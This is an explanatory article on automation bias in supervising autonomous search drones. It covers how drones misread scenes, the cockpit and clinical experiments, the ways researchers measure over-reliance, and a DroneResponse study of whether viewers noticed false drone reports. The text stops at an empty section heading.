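# Automation bias in the supervision of autonomous drones: do operators notice when a drone has misread its surroundings?

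## What does a drone supervisor do, and what is automation bias?

Autonomous drones are small aircraft that fly without a pilot on board and choose some of their own actions. People use them to search for missing persons, watch fires and deliver medical supplies. A supervisor on the ground, who often oversees several drones at once, sets their goals, follows the mission and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. The drones act on their software's interpretation of sensor data. That interpretation is sometimes wrong, and a drone may then respond to an event that never happened and report it to the supervisor as fact.

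Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, even when available evidence contradicts it. A supervisor with this bias might accept a drone's report when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Psychologists began studying it in airline cockpits in the early 1990s, and many of the terms researchers now use for drone supervisors come from that work.

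### From the camera to the screen

DroneResponse, a research system for searching an area with several small drones at once, shows how an event reaches a supervisor. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) describe the system's parts and use it to study how people respond to drones' explanations.

Suppose one of four drones is searching a field for a missing person. A computer on board runs the camera's images through an object detector, a program that has learned from many examples to find and name things in pictures. For each object it finds, the detector gives its place in the image, a label such as "person" and a confidence score. The score reflects how strongly the image fits what the program has learned to call a person, but a detector can give a wrong label a high score.

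Other software on the drone records its current state, such as searching or tracking, and holds the rules for switching between states. If the label is "person" and the score is high enough, the drone leaves its search pattern and follows the person. Similarly, if it detects rain or mist, it flies lower and slower so that its images stay usable, and nobody approves either change in advance.

The supervisor learns what a drone has done from the screen. In DroneResponse, a short notice of the event appears beside the drone's icon on a map, and a box in the drone's own colour explains how the drone responded and why. Live video from the drones runs down the right-hand side. The supervisor can acknowledge the new behaviour, suspend it or change its settings. After a trial with students, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang moved the relevant video frames into the box and showed the full box only when the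 drone's confidence fell below a set level. Above that level, a coloured border round the drone's panel was the only sign that the drone was acting on its own. This gives the supervisor less to read, but the supervisor also gets the least explanation when a drone misreads its surroundings with high confidence.

A misreading can arise at any point along this path. Mist or a poor angle can spoil the image, and the detector can mislabel even a clear one. In one scenario that the researchers staged, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. A low confidence threshold lets more balls pass as people, while a high one makes the drone fly past people whom the detector has only partly recognised. The rules for changing state then make the error more serious, because a drone that follows a ball has stopped searching. The message leaves out most of the uncertainty, so "person detected"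 looks the same whether the camera has found a person or a ball.

DroneResponse used YOLOv3, a detector that is now several generations old, so the ball example is weak evidence of how often current drones make mistakes. The sequence of detecting, acting and then reporting does not depend on the detector.

### What the supervisor can check

The video is usually the best evidence against a false report. If the object is large and sharp enough, the supervisor should be able to tell a ball from a person with one look at the right frame. But the supervisor sees through the same camera as the detector, so fog that confuses one may well confuse the other. The map can show that a report is implausible, for instance when a drone follows a "person" across the middle of a lake. Other drones can help if their cameras cover the same ground or the same weather. In a search they often do not, because the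 drones divide the area between them.

These checks take time, and the consequences of failing to make them depend on whether the drone needs a person's approval to act. With a human in the loop, the person makes the plans and approves the actions, and the machine carries them out. With a human on the loop, the machine decides and acts without approval, but the person may step in by overriding a decision, withdrawing a permission, making a new plan or taking control for a while. A distracted supervisor would only delay a drone that needs approval to start tracking, but would let one that doesn't need approval follow the ball.

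A drone can also miss an event. For example, a person lies in the field, but the detector gives no label or too low a score, so the drone sends no message. A false event report, in which the drone reports something that did not occur, at least directs the supervisor to one drone, place and moment to check. After a missed event, nothing prompts the supervisor to look. To notice the person, the supervisor would have to be watching that drone's video, among several, during the few seconds when the person was in view.

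To catch either mistake, supervisors need situation awareness, a term that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang take from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. It means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the case of the ball, perceiving would be seeing that the drone has left its search pattern, understanding would be knowing that a ball caused this, and anticipating would be realising that part of the field will now go unsearched. A supervisor who reads the message and believes it knows that the drone has left its pattern but not the real reason, and will probably feel well informed.

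### What counts as automation bias

The standard definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut. The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting or acting on a wrong machine report, as when the supervisor lets the drone track the ball. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not report it, as when the supervisor overlooks the person in the field.

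*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts such an error as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. By this test, a supervisor who accepts a false "person detected" while the video link is down has made a mistake but has not shown bias. The paper also excludes errors that result from an unreasonable workload. That exclusion is harder to apply, because the paper also lists workload among the factors that affect how strong the bias is, and drone supervisors may often be busy.

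Jovchevski and colleagues separate weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting the evidence, as when a supervisor never looks at the video. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as when a supervisor looks at the video, sees something round, and concludes that the software must be right. Putting the video frame next to the message should help with the weak form but may do nothing for the strong one.

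The weak form is similar to complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little because one assumes it is working properly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and attributed both to how people divide their attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

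Policy writing tends to use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the term to over-reliance on AI systems in general.

People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is correct or better than their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues note that it often follows seeing the machine fail. A supervisor who has watched a drone chase a ball may dismiss the next report, even though it concerns a real person. A low rate of commission errors is therefore not enough to show good supervision, because a supervisor who rejected every report would make no commission errors but would miss every person the drone correctly reported. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when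 it is wrong.

### The cockpit experiments

One of the best-known figures in the field comes from a simulated engine fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. The figures come from Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*. The percentages are correct but based on very few pilots, and someone who worked on the same recordings describes a rather different experiment.

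The simulation was a NASA test of new checklists. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, report that twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg trip. Some crews used a paper checklist, others used an electronic one on which they had to acknowledge every item, and the rest used an electronic one that marked completed items automatically. Segal (1994), who later analysed the video tapes in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, adds that each crew had two pilots and that four crews used each checklist.

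On the last leg, just after takeoff from San Francisco, an "Engine Fire" light and an audible warning came on for nine seconds. At about the same time, another aircraft radioed that it had hit birds. No other sign of fire followed, but both engines had lost power, the right one much more than the left. Mosier counted leaving both engines running as good performance and shutting one down as poor performance.

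| Checklist | Crews that shut down an engine |
|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 |
| Electronic, pilots acknowledge each item | 2 of 4 |
| Electronic, completed items marked automatically | 3 of 4 (one crew restarted it at once) |

So "75% against 25%" means three crews against one, and it leaves out the middle group. Segal says the checklists differed in how they tracked completed steps, and that all twelve crews got the misleading cue, a brief fire warning. By that account, the experiment tested whether crews with a more automated checklist checked less for themselves before acting on an alarm, not whether pilots obey a checklist that names the wrong engine. Segal also defines the error inconsistently, in one place as shutting down the left engine, which was the healthier of the two, and in another as shutting down either engine.

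Segal notes that Mosier did not do a rigorous statistical analysis of the findings, though with groups of four it could hardly have shown much. If four shutdowns were assigned at random among eight crews, the two groups of four would split three to one or wider about half the time. Other results from the same flights conflict. Crews whose checklists were more automated discussed fewer pieces of information, which fits the idea that they checked less. Yet the experienced pilot who observed from the cockpit gave the crews with the automatic checklist the highest marks for communication and decision making, 4.3 out of 5 against 3.88 for the paper crews. Segal blames the disagreement mainly on poorly designed rating scales.

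The 1992 paper claimed only that its results suggested that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information and "may lead to dangerous operational errors". The experiment is worth citing as the origin of a hypothesis, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common automation bias is.

Better evidence came from a larger experiment, which Skitka describes in full in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop program that simulated the monitoring work of a cockpit. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could miss events or be wrong, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Across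 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or about 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or about 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

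When asked afterwards, these students guessed on average that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can follow a machine's wrong instructions even when they underestimate its accuracy, and a supervisor who says that the drone is unreliable may still not be checking it.

Students with the aid nevertheless scored higher overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. All of this gain came from the 88 events on which the aid worked. On the twelve events where it failed, students with the aid got fewer than six right, while those without it got nearly all twelve. An average over a whole mission could hide the same pattern in drone supervision, with better results on most events and much worse ones on the few that the software misreads.

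The 65% may not apply to working supervisors, because the participants were students with nothing at stake and the aid failed twelve times in a little over an hour. Mosier and Skitka also studied professionals. For the 1998 paper, Mosier and colleagues had pilots who were used to modern computerised cockpits fly scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors.

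A recent figure from medicine is far lower. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's help. They found an automation bias rate of about 7%, but they counted only cases in which an expert dropped a correct initial estimate for wrong AI advice, whereas Skitka counted every wrong instruction that a student followed. Some of the gap between 65% and 7% comes from this difference in counting, though pathologists may well also be more careful than Skitka's students.

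## How is acceptance of a machine's report measured?

Like Skitka and the pathology researchers, many other researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found no agreed measure. Thirteen experiments reported how often people accepted wrong advice, eight how often they rejected right advice, eight how often they agreed with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and sixteen how often the final answer was correct.

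### The share of wrong reports that people accept

The most direct measure is the rate of commission errors:

acceptance rate = wrong reports accepted / wrong reports shown

A supervisor who sees ten false "person detected" messages and treats six as real has a 60% acceptance rate for false reports. To calculate this rate, researchers have to know whether each report is true, so they usually stage the false ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, also counts following incorrect advice as automation bias.

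The agreement fraction is a similar measure, but it is the share of all decisions in which the supervisor agrees with the drone. If a drone is right 90% of the time, a supervisor who accepts every report has an agreement fraction of 100%, and one who judges every report correctly has an agreement fraction of 90%. The two figures are close even though the first supervisor catches none of the drone's errors.

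Other researchers measure whether the person and the machine together are more accurate than the person alone, instead of measuring acceptance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this approach. Skitka's cockpit aid succeeded by that standard, even though it did harm when it failed.

It is also unclear what counts as accepting a drone's report. A supervisor who presses "acknowledge" may mean "I believe this" or only "I have read this". A more reliable test is an action that makes sense only if the supervisor believes the report, such as letting the drone keep tracking what it has identified as a person, or sending a rescue team.

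### Why bias needs a baseline

People also make mistakes without a machine. If fog makes a bush look like a person, many supervisors would report a person even if the drone sent no message. The simplest count attributes those errors to the machine too. Raees and Papangelis show that under what they call the traditional view, someone who was wrong before receiving wrong advice and stayed wrong afterwards counts as over-reliant, although the advice changed nothing.

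The remedy is to show the same scene to people who get no report, and subtract their error rate:

effect of the report = share who accept the false event with the report − share who see the same event without it

Suppose an experiment with two staged scenes gave these results:

| Scene | See a person without a report | Accept the false report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
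| Clear view | 2% | 40% | 38 points |

After the subtraction, the report did much more harm in the clear scene, where almost everyone could have seen the truth. The foggy scene looks like the worse case of bias only when judged by acceptance alone.

The subtraction also understates the report's effect in hard scenes, where fewer people would have been right without it and so fewer can be misled. In the foggy scene, only half would have been right. Dividing each difference by the share who would have been right gives an estimate of how many of those people the report misled, 20% in the fog and 39% in the clear view. This assumes that the false report didn't lead anyone to the right answer, which seems safe.

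A medical experiment shows how large the correction for unaided errors can be. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with it. On a set of diagnoses where nearly nine in ten of the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians who saw the predictions chose the right treatment 50% of the time. Without AI, clinicians got 62% of such decisions right. Wrong advice therefore accounts for about 12 of the 50 percentage points of error, and the difficulty of the cases accounts for the rest. Since every clinician did the unaided cases first, practice or fatigue may have affected the difference somewhat.

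Jabbour and colleagues also tried hiding the predictions that were likely to do harm. Clinicians who instead read that the model "defers to you" left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians with no AI did. So people behave differently when a machine withholds a prediction than when they have no machine. A drone experiment should therefore take its baseline from people who watch the video without any detector, not from the periods between a drone's reports.

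Skitka had a proper baseline in the students who worked without an aid. They made so few errors that subtracting their error rate leaves most of the 65% rate at which students with the aid followed its wrong instructions.

### Change of answer after advice

Another approach gives each participant their own baseline. The participant judges the scene alone, sees the machine's report, and then gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this procedure or a version of it with more steps. Researchers who study AI advice call any following of advice "reliance", a broader use than in alarm research, where the word means trusting the automation when it raises no alarm.

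Only disagreements are informative. If the first judgement already matches the report, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. With a drone that reports a person, that leaves four outcomes:

| First judgement | Drone's report | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
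| Nobody there (right) | Person (wrong) | Nobody there | Correct self-reliance |
| Nobody there (right) | Person (wrong) | Person | Over-reliance |
| Nobody there (wrong) | Person (right) | Person | Correct AI reliance |
| Nobody there (wrong) | Person (right) | Nobody there | Incorrect self-reliance |

From these come two scores, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and about half of the reviewed experiments use:

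relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR is the share of correct advice that people adopt after first disagreeing with it, and RSR is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Appropriate reliance means both are close to 1. A supervisor who accepts every report has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never changes their mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

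An older measure, the switch fraction, is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Given how often each kind of disagreement arose, the switch fraction comes to about 29%, but readers could not work out the two separate rates from that figure.

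Mixing them can also hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations that included examples took more good advice than people given explanations that only pointed to features of the case (higher RAIR), but also took more bad advice than people given no explanation (lower RSR). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case, in which explanations improved the overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

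A ratio of acceptance rates can give the same score to supervisors who behave very differently. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people accept correct advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. A supervisor who accepts 90% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice gets a ratio of 3. A supervisor who accepts 30% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice gets the same ratio, but would ignore most of the missing people that the drone finds.

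The rate depends just as much on the total that researchers divide by. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 experts judge 20 images each, which produced 560 pairs of estimates. Their automation bias rate of 7% is a share of all 560 pairs, so experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice in just under 40 of them. This error was impossible in many of the 560 pairs, because the expert was wrong to begin with or the AI was right. If it had been possible in only 200 pairs, dividing by those alone would have given a rate of nearly 20%.

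People also change their answers for no particular reason, and the pathologists gave their second estimate two weeks after the first. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) controlled for this in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen, saw a recommendation and answered again. On a fifth of the trials, they answered again without seeing a recommendation, which showed how much answers shifted on their own.

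For numerical answers like these, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A result of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average is typically about 0.3, but that could describe people who always move 30% of the way toward the advice or people who adopt three recommendations in ten and ignore the rest. Researchers tend to clip results, changing values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In Love and colleagues' data, 26% of values lay outside that range, and clipping them produced peaks at 0 and 1 that looked like deliberate strategies. The measure suits a drone's estimate of a position or a crowd size better than its report that it has detected someone.

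Love and colleagues also made the recommendations suddenly less accurate partway through. Participants still gave the first inaccurate recommendation an average weight of 0.50, before any feedback had shown it was wrong, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. Over the whole inaccurate phase, with feedback after every trial, the average weight was 0.32. Drone supervisors seldom learn so quickly that a report was false, so 0.50 is probably the more relevant figure for them.

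Change-of-answer experiments probably understate the weak form of automation bias in drone supervision, because asking for a first judgement makes participants look at the scene before the machine's report appears. A drone supervisor reads the report first and may never look at the video.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor may accept false reports because they are hard to tell from true ones, or because the supervisor is inclined to accept reports in general. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, here the share of true reports that the supervisor accepts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of false reports that the supervisor accepts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

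sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Z(50%) is 0, Z(90%) is about 1.28 and Z(10%) is about −1.28. A sensitivity of 0 means the supervisor accepts false reports as readily as true ones. A negative criterion means the supervisor leans towards accepting reports, and a positive one means the supervisor leans towards rejecting them.

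Suppose one supervisor accepts 90% of true reports and 40% of false ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.5, so they are equally good at telling true reports from false ones. Their criteria are about −0.5 and +0.5. The first accepts four times as many false reports only because that supervisor is more willing to accept any report, true or false. Sharper video should raise sensitivity, but it might do little for a supervisor who accepts reports too readily.

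The formulas give a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6 for the pooled rates from Berger and colleagues. People resisted 80% of the wrong advice, but mostly because they were reluctant to change their minds, as they could barely tell wrong advice from right.

Some researchers apply the formulas to the task itself, so that a hit means finding something that is there, regardless of the machine's report. Benk and Miller did this with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people who worked alone, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, so both groups accepted a theme on weaker evidence.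 Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this effect. The shift was modest, since the criterion was about 1.16 for people who worked alone, which is cautious, and even the group with explanations remained cautious.

These measures need many false reports. The formulas can't be used if a supervisor accepts none or all of them, because Z is then infinite. With only six false reports, one click changes F by 17 percentage points. Staging more false reports creates another problem, because people who repeatedly encounter errors become wary, as Love and colleagues' participants did.

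*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best strategy is to use two criteria, a lower one after the machine gives an alert and a higher one when it gives none. A supervisor who ignored the alert would waste information, so a lower criterion after an alert is not in itself a bias.

### When accepting a report is reasonable

How much a report should count depends on how often such reports are right, and a detector's accuracy alone does not settle that. Take a detector that finds 90% of people and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes. If p is the share of scenes that hold a person, and H and F now stand for the detector's own rates, then:

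chance that a report is right = p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

For 10,000 scenes this works out as follows:

| | 1% of scenes hold a person | 50% of scenes hold a person |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a person | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct reports | 90 | 4,500 |
| False reports | 495 | 250 |
| Chance that a report is right | 15% | 95% |

The first column might describe a sweep over open moorland, and the second a drone sent to places where someone has already reported a person. The detector and its message are the same in both. A supervisor who cannot see the video could reasonably accept every report on the second mission, because only 5% of them would be wrong. On the moorland sweep, 85% would be wrong.

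People are bad at this calculation. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a breast screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often mistake the 80% detection rate for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. A supervisor who knows that the detector "finds 90% of people" could easily make the same error.

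Acceptance rates measured in experiments can also mislead. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that hazards are usually rare in real work and that experimenters make them more common. Participants therefore have better reason to believe an alert than a working supervisor would, so a high acceptance rate in the laboratory may partly be a sensible response to the more frequent hazards.

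What counts as ignoring the evidence also depends on how common people are in the scenes. The detector reports a person in 90% of scenes that contain one and in 5% of empty scenes, so its report multiplies the odds that someone is there by 18. Suppose the supervisor then sees nobody in the video, and that this happens ten times as often in empty scenes as in scenes with a person. That divides the odds by ten. The chance that someone is there is then still 64% if half of all scenes contain a person, but below 2% if only one in a hundred does.

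So on the first mission, a supervisor who sees nobody but accepts the drone's report anyway is probably right. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias if the report turned out to be false. However, the calculation assumes that the detector and the supervisor make mistakes independently, which is doubtful in fog.

Whether a supervisor should follow up a report also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Even on the moor, where a report has a 15% chance of being right, following it up makes sense if missing a person is more than about five and a half times as bad as following up a false report. A supervisor can therefore send the drone for a closer look without believing the report, and an experimenter who counts that decision as acceptance will overstate bias.

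### What the supervisor looked at

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the experimenter also knows whether the supervisor checked the report. Schuler uses the term "alarm validity information" for what the supervisor can check it against, which could come from a photograph, a video feed or a visit in person. In a simulator, researchers can record whether the supervisor opened the video and use an eye tracker to see whether the supervisor looked at the right panel before answering. This helps to separate weak automation bias from strong, though someone who looks and still accepts a false report may instead have missed the ball or made the sort of bet described above.

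Gaze data cannot show which of these happened, because people can look straight at something without noticing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the availability of a cue and a person's ability to detect it as separate conditions for good oversight. An eye tracker records where the eyes pointed, which falls between the two.

A log of the supervisor's checks should also distinguish reading the drone's explanation from opening its video. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of an AI system's explanations said they relied on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less.

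Checking infrequently can be reasonable. Schuler combined earlier experiments and found that operators checked more often when the automation performed worse, as they should. In Schuler's own experiments, participants watched for threats while doing a tracking task, and they gave up some accuracy on the threats to have more attention for the tracking. A supervisor with four drones faces a similar choice, so researchers need to estimate how much checking would be best before they can say that someone checked too little. Schuler proposes a way to calculate this, but says that it needs more testing.

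### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

To find out what a supervisor believes is happening, researchers can stop the simulation and ask. In the best-known method, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the scenario, hides the displays, asks questions and compares the answers with what was true at that moment. For the drone that follows a ball, the experimenter might ask which drone has left its search pattern, what it is following and which part of the field will go unsearched. Each question tests one of the three parts of situation awareness.

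In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, the experimenters froze a flight simulator six times, for up to five minutes each time, and asked 38 written questions in all. Participants had to turn to the right to answer, so they could not see the flight displays.

SAGAT has better support than most alternatives. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of 152 studies in which the technique detected an expected difference in situation awareness 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, it did so 94% of the time. Success here means finding the difference researchers expected, so both figures may be somewhat too high if studies that didn't find one went unpublished.

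Using the measure as intended includes analysing the answers question by question or by level of awareness. The flight-simulator experimenters instead added all the answers into one total. In a study of false event reports, a single total could hide the error that matters, because a supervisor could answer 37 of 38 questions correctly and be wrong only about the ball.

The questions can also change what they are meant to measure. "Is drone 2 following a person?" can raise a doubt the supervisor might not otherwise have had, whereas "What is drone 2 following?" is less suggestive. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT is more sensitive when the questions come at random moments than when they all come at the end. But a false event may last only a few seconds, and random freezes will often miss it. In a related technique, the Situation Present Assessment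 Method, operators answer questions while they work, which avoids the freeze but gives a busy supervisor one more thing to attend to.

### Trust questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust the machine is easier than any of these measures, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included self-ratings of trust, confidence or something similar. Such ratings can be higher or lower than people's behaviour suggests. People may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, or distrust one they have no choice but to use. Skitka's students, for instance, followed an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

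*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army experiment that tested the link with 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator, handling four tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one.

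Participants who were generally more trusting also gave the system higher ratings (p = 0.047). But neither general trust nor the system's rating predicted how long they left the automation on (p above 0.48), whether they switched it on unprompted (p = 0.74 and 0.99) or whether they followed a prompt (p = 0.72 and 0.39). The task and their reported workload were better predictors. They switched on the automation in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. Their use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability.

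Stated trust may still be related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. A study with 17 participants would detect a correlation of that size only about 40% of the time, so the aviators' results are compatible with a modest link.

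Ranes and colleagues also measured how much aviators used the automation, not whether they caught its errors. A supervisor's trust rating is at best a weak predictor of how often that person will accept the drone's reports, and neither study shows that trust ratings can predict who will accept a false report.

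## Do people notice when a drone reports an event that did not happen?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang came closest to testing this directly, in an experiment on DroneResponse published in 2021. They showed people recordings of simulated missions in which a drone sometimes reported a person or mist that was not there. Five of the seven drone experts who watched believed that a person was there when none was. The researchers concluded that the drones' explanations had made automation bias worse, but their experiment could not show that.

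### Five recorded missions

The researchers flew simulated drones in DroneResponse and recorded the supervisor's screen for about 90 seconds at a time. They used real footage for the drones' camera feeds, some from YouTube and some from their own flights, and added bad weather with video-editing software.

| Video | What the drones reported | What was really there |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | A person, whom the drone starts to track | An object on the ground |
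| V2 | Mist, so the drone flies lower and slower | Mist |
| V3 | Mist (one drone) and a person (another) | Only the person |
| V4 | Mist (one drone) and a person (another) | Only the person |
| V5 | A mechanical failure (one drone) and a change of route (another) | Both |

V3 and V4 contain the same pair of events, but V3 has only the short notice beside each drone and the coloured border round its panel. V4 also has the full explanation box, including the video frames the drone based its decision on.

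Most of the viewers were crowd workers, paid to do small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each watched one randomly chosen video and earned $2 for about 13 minutes' work. After 109 workers passed a screening test, the researchers threw out 31 responses as vague or irrelevant and three more for other reasons. That should have left 75 responses, but they analysed 78. Throwing out the vague answers probably removed some of the least attentive viewers, so those who remained may have noticed more than crowd workers usually would.

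The seven experts watched all five videos in random order. The researchers found these experts through their own contacts. The group included pilots, software developers and three people who study computer vision for drones, but apparently no firefighters or rescue workers.

All participants acted as emergency responders monitoring a search. Following the SAGAT method, the researchers froze the video after a drone explained its behaviour and asked participants to describe what was happening. Crowd workers also answered multiple-choice questions and rated their workload.

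### What the viewers noticed

The multiple-choice questions covered what had triggered the drone's action, whether its speed and height had changed, and whether the action was fair. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang used the answers to calculate how much of the "mission status" the crowd workers got right. They also read the written descriptions to see which workers knew what the drones had done.

| Video | False reports | Crowd workers who knew of every drone action | Mission status right | Median workload |
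|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 of 1 | 87.5% | 23% | 66 |
| V2 | 0 of 1 | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| V3 | 1 of 2 | 64% | 39.5% | 86 |
| V4 | 1 of 2 | 48% | 32% | 84.5 |
| V5 | 0 of 2 | 70% | 49% | 74 |

Nearly everyone who watched V1 understood that the drone had begun to track something, but on average they got less than a quarter of the mission status right. When there were two events, scores were also lower if one of the reports was false.

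V1 had the worst scores and the lowest workload, so its viewers apparently did not find the task especially hard. Excessive workload therefore can't explain their errors, though it might explain those in V3 and V4. The researchers suspect that time pressure makes automation bias worse, but V1 gives little support for this, because only one comment from its viewers was about things happening too fast, compared with seven each for V4 and V5.

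The paper reports how many experts accepted the false detection of a person, but not what share of crowd workers did. Five of the seven experts accepted the drone's action in V1 and believed that there was a person in the scene. Three of the seven studied computer vision for drones, so at least one of the five must work on this kind of software.

The experts also did poorly when a drone reported mist that wasn't there. In V3, all seven confirmed from the video that one drone had found a real person, and six knew what both drones had done, but only two noticed that the other drone's action was wrong. In V4, five found the real person but were unsure about the details of the other event.

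Seven people are too few to estimate a rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate among experts like these, based on five out of seven, runs from about 29% to 96%. For the two out of seven who caught the error in V3, the interval runs from about 4% to 71%. Three of the eight reports the experts saw were false, which may have made them warier in the later videos than a supervisor whose drones seldom make mistakes.

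People may have missed the false mist partly because they sensibly gave it low priority. In V3 and V4, most crowd workers watched the video from at least one of the drones that had reported something, but only about 20% watched both. One worker read the notice about mist and then compared the drones' heights to make sure they would not collide. An expert said that weather did not seem important enough for an alert. A drone that slows down for mist that isn't there wastes some time, but this does less harm than following a person it has falsely detected.

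The experts did much better when an alert showed that a drone needed help. In V5, a drone could not return to its launch point, so its status changed to "Needs Manual Control" and an icon blinked. All but one of the experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken control. A drone that has misread its surroundings cannot trigger this kind of alert, because its software has not registered a problem.

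### Could the viewers have seen the truth?

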